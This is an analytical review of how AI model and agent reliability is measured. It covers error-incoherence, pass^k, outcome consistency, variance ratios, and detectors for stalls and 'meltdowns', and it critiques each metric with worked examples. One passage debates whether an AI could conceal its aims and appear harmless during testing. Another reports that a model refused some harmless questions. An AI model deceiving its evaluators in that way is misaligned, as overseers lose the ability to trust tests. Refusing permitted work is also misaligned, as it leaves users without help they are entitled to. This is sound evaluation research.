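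One of the paper's authors replied that two of the three comparisons, the synthetic networks and the 2023 survey, showed a robust rise with intelligence, and that only the language models gave a mixed result. The paper presents the survey again alongside the new experiments. The author also defended the value of small networks, arguing that trends in their losses have often continued in far larger models, and that measured trends are a better guide to future AI than thought experiments.

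Counting comparisons gives too much weight to the weaker ones. The survey recorded opinions, and the largest synthetic network has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the smallest Gemma 3 model. Only the language model results bear directly on whether larger language models make more erratic errors, and those results varied with question difficulty and model family. Trends in particular kinds of error also reverse more easily than trends in overall loss, as the U-shaped results from the Inverse Scaling Prize showed.

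### How accuracy affects the measure

Error-incoherence, which Hägele and colleagues present as a way to separate the type of error from the rate of error, does so only partly. A short calculation, not taken from their paper, shows this.

Take a single task that a model passes with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1 and the average score is p, so:

bias² = (1 − p)²

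variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

Error-incoherence on such a task equals the success rate. A model that passes 20% of the time scores 0.2 and one that passes 80% scores 0.8, so the better model must appear more erratic. The four-option example gives the same result when all the wrong answers are the same option, and spreading them across several options raises the score.

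The score still has a practical meaning. If a model that usually passes has just failed, trying again will probably work. But this follows from the success rate alone, so a rise in error-incoherence on such tasks does not show that the model is failing in a new way.

Over many tasks, the measure becomes

error-incoherence = sum of p(1 − p) ÷ sum of (1 − p)

This is an average of the success rates, with each task weighted by how often the model fails it. Tasks the model always passes don't count, and tasks it always fails count the most. The measure can therefore fall even as accuracy rises, as the following invented example shows.

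| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| **100 hard questions** | | |
| Success rate on each | 10% | 40% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **100 easy questions** | | |
| Success rate on 90 of them | 80% | 98% |
| Success rate on the other 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The last ten questions might have a wrong answer key, or depend on a misconception that every model picked up in training. The small model's occasional slips on the other 90 questions outnumber its ten fixed errors. The large model rarely slips on those 90, so most of its errors are the fixed ones.

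In this example, as in the Qwen3 results, errors become less erratic on easy questions and more erratic on hard ones. The example also suggests why variance fell so slowly on hard questions. Variance, p(1 − p), is largest when p is one half, so a model that improves from 30% to 70% has the same variance before and after, while its bias² drops from 0.49 to 0.09. Changes in accuracy could therefore produce the whole pattern, but confirming that they did would require each model's success rate on each question.

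Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, and accuracy does not explain this as easily. Models do worse on questions they reason about for longer, so if all the questions in a group were alike, error-incoherence would have fallen with length. It may have risen because the groups contain different mixtures of fixed and occasional errors, or because the wrong answers are more spread out when the reasoning is long.

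The KL measure is less simply related to accuracy. In one format, frontier models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that reported 40% for A and 60% for B on every attempt would have an error-incoherence of zero because its answer never changes, while a model that chose A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time would score 0.4 on the Brier version. Error-incoherence therefore depends partly on whether a model expresses uncertainty by stating probabilities or by varying its answers.

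When models choose a single option, the KL measure rises faster than accuracy. The measure uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is not finite, so the researchers replaced zeros with a probability of about one in a trillion. If all the wrong answers fall on one option, error-incoherence is then roughly p ÷ (1 − p) when the success rate p is below one half, and close to 1 when it is above. A success rate of 40% gives 0.67 instead of 0.4, and 60% gives almost 1. On a single question, a modest gain in accuracy can therefore shift the KL measure from indicating mostly systematic errors to almost entirely erratic ones.

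### What "incoherence" seems to mean

RobertM objected mainly to the name "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, so readers would take "more incoherent" to mean less able to carry out a plan, which the measure doesn't imply. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It is highly "incoherent" because nearly all of its error comes from variance, but it hardly ever makes a mistake. A broken model that always gives the same answer has no variance, so it would count as perfectly "coherent".

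One of the paper's authors accepted much of this and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, since the measure compares errors across repeated samples of the same task. The author said "coherence" could also refer to how few errors a model makes, or to whether the errors within a single response go together, neither of which the paper had studied.

The researchers then revised the work. The earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, in the listing for the ICLR 2026 conference, reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract describes the models' failures as incoherent, rather than the models themselves, and calls the measure "error-incoherence". The researchers also rewrote a blog post about the paper, and one of them admitted that the post had been hasty. The original post said that scale does not imply "supercoherence", while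 the new version says that scale does not imply more coherent errors. The revised abstract still predicts that future AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

That prediction remains in dispute. RobertM argued that the paper ignores the possibility that an AI could hide its aims and look erratic but friendly throughout testing. An author replied that such an AI would count as biased because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. The outcome would be biased, but a test can only detect that bias if the AI acts on its hidden aim during the test. Low bias on science questions and software faults is weak evidence about what a model would do when it had something to gain.

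One commenter defended the paper, arguing that erratic failures are evidence, even if only slight, against the idea that models become skilled before they acquire the right goals. If that idea were right, their failures should look like those of the CoinRun agent, which ran expertly to the wrong place in level after level. The commenter thought it would be fair to say that the evidence is extremely weak, but that it is good to have any way of studying the question.

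Variation can also be useful. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random, so that an opponent cannot predict them. Someone using a model for creative writing may want a different draft each time. The measure makes sense only where there is one right outcome, and the researchers acknowledge that they need well-defined targets such as answer keys and unit tests. Unfamiliar decisions often have no single right outcome. On the audit-log ticket, switching between the two correct responses would count as variance unless the scorer had decided beforehand that both were right.

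### Different causes behind the same score

An erratic error can have several causes, and the measure counts them together. One critic described three ways an agent can go wrong. It may read an important fact early in a long task and lose track of it by the time it matters. It may never look for the fact, although one question or search would have found it. Or it may have all the facts in view and still weigh them wrongly.

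The critic expected the first cause, losing track of a fact, to account for most of the erratic errors in long tasks, because it becomes more likely as a task gets longer. The critic had not tested this, but researchers could rerun the failed tasks and repeat the important fact just before the decision. If that corrects the error, the agent had lost track of the fact. They could then give the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information, which would show whether it had failed to look. Errors that remain after both changes would come from bad judgment.

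The causes also don't match up neatly with bias and variance. Most agents in the audit-log experiment never asked a person about the missing rule. That is the second cause, but because they failed every time, their error would count as entirely systematic. An agent that sometimes asked would have the same weakness and a higher error-incoherence. A company therefore can't use error-incoherence to identify the cause it needs to fix.

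### Counting repeated mistakes

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the size comparison, but two 2026 benchmarks that approach the question differently suggest that many errors are systematic.

*MortarBench* (2026) tests agents that process mortgage applications. Each question comes with two versions of the documents, so the researchers could check whether an agent that failed on one version also failed on the other. They calculated a risk ratio:

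risk ratio = P(second wrong, if first wrong) ÷ P(second wrong, if first right)

A ratio of 1 would mean the errors were unrelated. The ratios ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for Gemini, with GPT-5.5 at 6.8. The researchers concluded that consistent false beliefs caused the vast majority of errors.

The ratio doesn't fully support that conclusion, because questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and gets each of the others right half the time, by chance. If it gets one version of a question wrong, the question must be one of the uncertain ones, so the chance of an error on the second version is 50%. If it gets the first version right, the question is probably one of the easy ones, and the chance of an error on the second is only 17%. The risk ratio is 3, the same as Mistral's, although the model has no false beliefs. If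 only about 17% of the questions are uncertain, the ratio rises to 10.7.

In this example, the more accurate model has the higher risk ratio and so looks more systematic. If each answer counted only as right or wrong, both models would have an error-incoherence of 0.5, because each gives a wrong answer half the time on the questions it sometimes misses. The two measures can therefore suggest different effects of capability even when the kind of error has not changed.

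Counting how often a model repeats the same wrong answer is more informative. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) did this with a test in which models follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colors. Each model saw 300 images three times. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 41.7% of the time for Kimi K3, 46.5% for GPT-5.4 and 74.3% for GLM-4.6V. Random errors would rarely match because so many sequences are possible, so most of the repeated errors must have come from something in the images that misled the model.

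This count of how often two wrong answers agree depends less directly on accuracy, because it includes only failed attempts. In the four-option example, both models are 40% accurate, but two wrong answers always agree for the model whose errors all fall on B, and agree a third of the time for the model whose errors are spread evenly. The count also depends on how many wrong answers are plausible, so it works best for comparing models on the same tasks.

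Neither benchmark compares models of different sizes within one family. To find out whether larger models fail more erratically in unfamiliar situations, researchers could run several sizes of one model on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same tasks, then compare how often two failed attempts agree. As with any study of failures, they should repeat the comparison at matched accuracy.

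## Do larger models act more consistently?

An agent that handled a refund request correctly yesterday may get the same request wrong today. Whether larger models seem more consistent depends heavily on how researchers score repeated attempts, because some scoring methods count repeated failure as consistency and others do not.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarize repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed, and it comes from the makers of τ-bench. If a model solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then:

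pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 66%. Pass@4 is useful to a mathematician who can check several proofs and keep the one that works, while a help desk needs pass^4 because each customer gets only one attempt.

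When there are many tasks, both figures also depend on how the successes are spread across them. In the invented example below, two models each succeed in 60% of their attempts at 100 tasks.

| | Always solves 60 tasks, never the other 40 | Solves each task 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 60% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 13% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench's result for GPT-4o, which succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but had only a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only rarely.

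Researchers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs with c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. A model that succeeds in five runs out of six has a pass^4 of 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and that shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

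Kelly and colleagues applied these measures to their easy questions, which form 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the task. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on this score.

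Much of the fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt would get 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on a few questions. The strict score also magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts had to be correct.

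Within each company, the more expensive models generally had higher strict scores, with two exceptions. Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, ahead of the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused some harmless questions.

Higher accuracy alone would raise the strict score, so the ranking does not show whether the remaining failures are of a different kind. The published figures allow a separate check. Dividing the chance that four attempts all fail by the chance that one fails gives the chance that a model, having failed a question once, would fail it on the next three attempts too:

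repeat-failure rate = (1 − pass@4) ÷ (1 − pass@1)

| Model | One attempt fails | Four attempts all fail | Repeat-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
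| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |

The failure rate varies by a factor of 14 across these models, but the repeat-failure rate stays between 52% and 71% for all of them except Astra. On these questions, stronger models mostly fail less often, though their remaining failures are slightly more likely to repeat. Nearly all of Astra's failures repeated, but its 2.2% failure rate amounts to only about a dozen questions.

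Failure on one question did not reliably predict failure on its variants. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed the same variant. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions combined. A small change to a familiar task can therefore mislead almost every model, whatever its size.

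More reasoning made some models much more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort. Its chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right, a very easy standard to meet, was close to 100% at both settings.

The researchers did not measure how consistent people are, because no one answered the same question twice. On the original questions, 90.8% of people's answers were right, which is below the best models' accuracy on single attempts.

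### Outcomes, actions and costs

An agent can reach the same result each time by different routes and at different costs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of results, routes and costs in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had checked.

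The score for consistent outcomes is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that an agent solves five times out of five scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Two scores compare the agent's actions across two runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. The second compares the order of the actions. It is calculated by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, reads the policy and issues a refund, but on the next run reads the policy first. The first score is 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, because turning one order into the other takes two changes in a sequence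 of three.

Agents scored much higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a "what but not when" pattern. The order score is bound to be stricter, because two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. A different order may be harmless, as in the refund example, although it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

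To score how consistently a model used resources such as money, time and tool calls, the researchers divided the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averaged these ratios, and took e to the power of minus the result. If the average ratio is 0.5, the score is e^−0.5, or 0.61. Resource use varied more on GAIA than on the airline tasks, and for most models it became less predictable as GAIA's tasks got harder. Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions on the hard tasks.

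Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model's runs differ more because it knows more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but the test settings probably also favored some of the smaller models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove the effect of sampling, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their normal sampling. This difference could explain part of the extra variation among stronger models.

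The robustness scores come closest to measuring behavior in unfamiliar situations. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail a fifth of the time, then divided accuracy after the change by accuracy before it. Most models scored near the maximum for changed formats and failing tools, so those scores hardly distinguish large models from small ones. The effect of rewording the instructions varied widely between models, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run the wrong web search.

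### When constant failure counts as consistency

The outcome score treats success and failure alike. An agent that fails a task five times out of five has a p of zero, and (0 − 1)² is 1, the same score as for five successes. The formula can also be written as

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

where p(1 − p) is again the variance between attempts. A model with overall accuracy a can never score below (2a − 1)². With 10% accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.64, while with 60% accuracy it is 0.04. A weak model therefore gets a good score for consistency almost automatically.

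An appendix to the study describes the score as adjusted for accuracy, but the published formula divides the variance by 0.25 at every level of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues do recognize the effect in one place, where they note that some models had more consistent outcomes on GAIA's harder tasks and suggest that these models failed them every time.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed three runs by each of 22 models on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in real software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. All three runs failed in 65% of model-task pairs, all three succeeded in 12.5%, and the results were mixed in 22.5%. The last column of the table below applies the outcome formula from Rabanser and colleagues to these figures.

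| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Share of solved tasks with mixed results | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 57.4% | 30.6% | 47% | 0.76 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 39.8% | 13.0% | 67% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 46.0% | 18.0% | 61% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.3% | 6.3% | 75% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3% | 2.8% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.93 |

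Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest outcome consistency because it failed 92% of the tasks on every run. It solved no task three times. Measuring how often a model gets mixed results on tasks it can solve nearly reverses the ranking from the same runs, making Flash the least consistent model in the table and Claude 4.5 Opus the most consistent.

Lee's measure is also biased, since it favors strong models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any run. Of the tasks it solves at least once in three runs, almost all will have mixed results. If the chance is 90%, only 27% will. Even pass^k rises with accuracy, though it at least scores constant failure as zero.

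A fairer comparison uses models with about the same success rate. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast both succeeded in about 19% of Lee's runs. Of the tasks it solved at least once, Grok failed 83% in at least one other run, compared with 62% for o3. Models with similar accuracy can thus differ in consistency, but neither company publishes parameter counts, so we can't tell whether this difference is related to size.

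### Where good and bad runs part ways

Lee also studied what distinguishes a successful run from a failed one by the same model on the same task. This comparison holds both the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed. For each task, Lee identified the canonical tools, meaning those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's adherence to this canonical path is

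adherence = tools in both sets ÷ tools in either set

A run that uses all three canonical tools and one other scores 3/4.

Across 488 pairings that had both successful and failed runs, adherence to the canonical tools was 0.060 higher in the successful runs. The difference is statistically clear but small, and successful runs had higher adherence in only 60% of the pairings. The gap was close to zero in the first half of a run and widened toward the end. After one call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

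In one example, the model GLM-4.6 made two attempts to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for managing software projects. Both runs began with the same five tool calls. The successful run finished on its sixth call, while the other switched to a different tool for fetching web pages, made 32 more calls outside the canonical set and never wrote the file.

Lee concludes that gradual, random drift from the canonical path causes such failures. But the drift may instead result from a run that is already going badly. An agent that gets an unusable web page will try other tools, which would also make the gap widen late. Lee proposes an experiment that could settle this, in which researchers would copy a drifting run, steer one copy back toward the canonical tools and leave the other alone.

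Lee's explanation is also hard to test on the most unfamiliar tasks. Researchers need at least three successful runs to identify the canonical tools, and several of the Toolathlon tasks had no successful runs. Some tasks have more than one good solution, so an agent can leave the usual path without making a mistake.

### Longer tasks and the variance ratio

Khanal and colleagues examined how consistency changes as tasks get longer. Their 396 tasks cover programming, web research and document processing, and would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs. In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

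Most of these models have published parameter counts, which makes it easier to compare their performance with their size. The largest models did best, but larger models did not always beat smaller ones. On the longer half of the tasks, Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters) succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 45% for Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Results on short tasks also poorly predicted results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both succeeded about 75% of the time on the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen only 34.3%.

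To measure how length affects variability, the researchers calculated

variance ratio = variance of success on longer tasks ÷ variance of success on shorter tasks

The four strongest models had ratios between 2.37 and 2.60, while Llama 3.1 8B had a ratio of 0.26. Khanal and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability. They argue that a strong model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on long tasks, while a weak one always fails.

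The success rates alone can produce these ratios. DeepSeek V3 succeeded 93.3% of the time on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones. Using p(1 − p) for the variance, its ratio should be

(0.832 × 0.168) ÷ (0.933 × 0.067) = 2.2

The same calculation for seven of the models gives the following results.

| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Ratio predicted from success rates | Reported ratio |
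|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

For all ten models, the prediction falls within the 95% confidence interval that Khanal and colleagues report. The ratio therefore provides almost no information beyond the two success rates, and it is not evidence that long tasks make strong models more erratic than those rates imply. It would also be zero for a model that solves every long task and for one that solves none.

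The ratio also does not measure consistency directly, because the paper defines variance across different tasks rather than across repeated attempts at the same task. A model that solves the same half of the long tasks every time would have high variance even though it is perfectly consistent.

### Detecting a "meltdown"

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect the moment when an agent falls apart, which they call a meltdown. Their detector looks at the agent's last five tool calls and calculates the entropy, a measure of variety:

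H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. The detector reports a meltdown when H is above 1.711 and higher than it was five calls earlier.

| Last five calls | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Three tools, used twice, twice and once | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

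In practice, the detector flags a meltdown when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls and its choice of tools has recently become more varied. On the longest tasks, it flagged meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in no more than 4% of any other model's. These two models also completed the largest share of the work on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt ambitious plans and sometimes lose control of them.

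Ordinary exploration can also trigger the detector. An agent that lists the files in a folder, reads one, searches the web, opens a page and writes its answer has used five different tools in five calls. That gives the highest possible entropy, even though the agent may be working sensibly. Agents that make more calls also have more chances to trigger the detector.

The detector also misses repeated calls, a familiar way of getting stuck, because repetition lowers the entropy. An agent that calls the same tool five times in a row has an entropy of zero. Khanal and colleagues include such loops in their description of a meltdown and suggest that repeated calls to one tool help explain the high meltdown rates in strong models, but those calls would make the detector less likely to react. A meltdown rate of zero for a small model therefore does not mean that it worked steadily.

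The 19% figure shows that DeepSeek V3 often used a wide variety of tools on long tasks. Researchers could test whether those runs were really breaking down by comparing the success rates of runs with and without a reported meltdown, at the same length and on the same tasks.

### Choices that fit together

Consistency can also mean that a model's choices fit together. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by having models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then tried to explain the choices with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a numerical value. According to the summary in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), these functions fit the choices of larger models more closely.

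A harder test did not find the same effect of size. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the statements from that research and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. An invented example would be an endangered species that recovers slightly, substantially or completely. They compared every version with 30 other statements, asking each model to choose 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose the statement at least as often each time it becomes more desirable:

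p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ ... ≤ p₇

A single dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed in the following shares of cases.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model was the most coherent in both columns. Reasoning made more difference than size. Ministral 3B, with only 3 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, scored 58.2%, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But turning on reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

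Consistency also depended on the subject. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning was perfectly coherent about life and species but passed only 47% of the tests about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text.

This test has a weakness similar to the outcome score's. A model that always chooses the other statement has seven win rates of zero, which never dip, so it passes even though it ignores how desirable each version is. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 80.1%, but its average win rates were also unusually flat, so the score may not mean that its values are the most coherent.

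Larger models could still have more coherent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues found, without being more consistent agents. They tested short choices with no correct answer, while an agent has to carry out a long series of steps. An agent that always prefers a solved ticket to an unsolved one may still solve it on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Coherent preferences can also favor the wrong outcome every time. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes recent tests in which leading models were fairly coherent, but their actions could still depart from their stated beliefs and implied preferences. On the audit-log ticket, for example, an agent might say it would rather ask a person than guess, and then guess anyway because it did not notice that a rule was missing.

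## What do small and large agents do when they get stuck?

An agent that gets stuck on the audit-log ticket may repeat the same steps, keep planning without acting, or give up when it could still take a useful step. These behaviors leave different traces in the record of a run, so researchers need a separate detector for each.

### How to detect a stall

The simplest way to detect a stuck agent is to check for repeated tool calls. In the hacking tests of its joint exercise, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counted an agent as looping if it called the same tool with identical arguments at least three turns in a row. One agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a session three times in a row.

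An agent can also repeat its reasoning. The institutes compared each written thought with the one before it using Jaccard similarity, which is usually calculated as

similarity = words in both thoughts ÷ words in either thought

They flagged any pair of thoughts that scored above 75% as stagnant. Two thoughts of ten different words each score 9/11, or 82%, if they share nine words, and 8/12, or 67%, if they share eight.

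*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also tracks what the agent's actions change. It counts an action as part of a loop if the agent immediately repeats it in the same situation without making progress. The loop ratio is the share of all actions in such loops.

Giving up is easy to detect if the agent has a command for it. Deliberating without acting is harder to detect because it shows up as a lack of action, so researchers usually have an AI judge read the whole run.

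| Form of stalling | What the detector looks for | What it can miss | What it can flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Same tool and arguments, three turns running | Alternating between two useless calls | Checking whether a slow job has finished |
| Repeated reasoning | Successive thoughts that overlap by more than 75% | The same failed plan in new words | A long plan with one important change |
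| Early termination | A give-up command or a statement of defeat | A bad answer submitted just to finish | A justified stop on an impossible task |
| Deliberation without action | A judge's score for the whole run | Anything the judge's instructions leave out | Careful planning before a risky step |

The "meltdown" detector from Khanal and colleagues cannot replace any of these, because it reacts to variety in tool use and not to repetition.

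### One agent loops, another gives up

The joint exercise applied several of these detectors to the same two agents, Model E and Model F.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with repeated calls | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with repeated reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed runs that the agent abandoned | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Failed Cybench runs that used up their tokens | 81% | 19% |

When stuck, Model E kept looping long after it had stopped trying new approaches, while Model F tended to quit. In one run, Model F wrote that the challenge was probably too difficult for its skills. Despite looping, Model E solved more of the Intercode tasks in one set of baseline runs, 67.5% compared with 56.5% for Model F.

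An agent that tries to give up can be counted as looping instead. In one run that the reasoning detector flagged, the agent announced on two successive turns that it was giving up and wrote out the give-up command both times, but the command evidently had no effect. If it had worked, the run would have counted as early termination.

Giving up can also be a reasonable response to a broken test. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. On one task, both agents failed all ten attempts, probably because the test environment blocked a download. The International Network notes that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a more capable model would probably have found. Model F also caused some of its own problems by calling nonexistent tools in 33% of its runs, compared with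 2% for Model E.

The institutes describe both models as open-source but don't give their names or parameter counts. The models they label "larger" and "smaller" took part in separate tests on fraud and data leaks. The comparison shows that two agents can get stuck in nearly opposite ways on the same tasks, but it provides no evidence about size. Telling the agents to reason step by step also made some difference, with Model F abandoning 30% to 33% of its failed runs instead of about 40%.

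### Do small agents stall differently?

*Blind Spots* addresses size more directly by comparing GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, with two models of 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for command-line work. All three attempted the 100 tasks of TBLite and the 89 harder ones of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include configuring servers and repairing software.

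GPT-5 then checked a sample of the failed runs for a list of faults. A run could have several faults, and retrying a failed step in different words counted as repetition. The main faults were the same at both sizes but more common in the small models' failed runs, so the researchers conclude that small agents have the same problems as large ones, only more often. One form of stalling, carrying on after the agent should have stopped, was about equally common in all three.

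The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison includes only one large model, from a different developer than the small ones, and an AI judge assigned the labels. The researchers also did not compare failures at matched accuracy. The small models failed many tasks that GLM-5.2 could solve, so some of their extra repetition may come from difficulty, as in the joint exercise.

### Starting again

If an agent is stuck, a fresh attempt may succeed. The researchers ran each model 32 times on every task and got these results on TBLite.

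| | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% |

Many of the small models' failures were therefore bad runs on tasks they could sometimes solve. Tmax-9B led Qwen3.5-9B by 13 points with one attempt but trailed it slightly with 32 attempts, so its extra training seems to have made it more reliable without widening the range of tasks it could solve.

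Repeated attempts help small models, but whether they help them catch up with large ones depends on the measure. *Blind Spots* reports that they narrow the gap, which is true in percentage points. Tmax-9B trails GLM-5.2 by 17.7 points on one attempt and by 8.0 after 32. But GLM-5.2 was approaching 100% and had less room to improve. In log-odds, the gap is 0.78 both times, and the ratio of failures grows. Tmax-9B fails 1.65 times as often as GLM-5.2 on one attempt and leaves twice as many tasks unsolved after 32.

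On the harder test, Tmax-9B needed 32 attempts to reach 61.8%, about what GLM-5.2 achieved with one. The gap also varied with the scaffold. Over three trials on TBLite, GLM-5.2 led Tmax-9B by 18 points in one scaffold and by 37 in another. GLM-5.2 scored 79.7% in those trials with the scaffold that the researchers say they used for their main experiments, so its true lead on one attempt may be larger than 17.7 points.

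### Recognizing a solution

Extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. To test whether models can do this, the researchers gave each model the same 32 runs by Qwen3.5-9B on every task. The model read the log of each run, without the agent's private reasoning, and scored how likely the run was to have succeeded. The researchers then checked how often the highest-scoring run was correct.

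| Who chose the run | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

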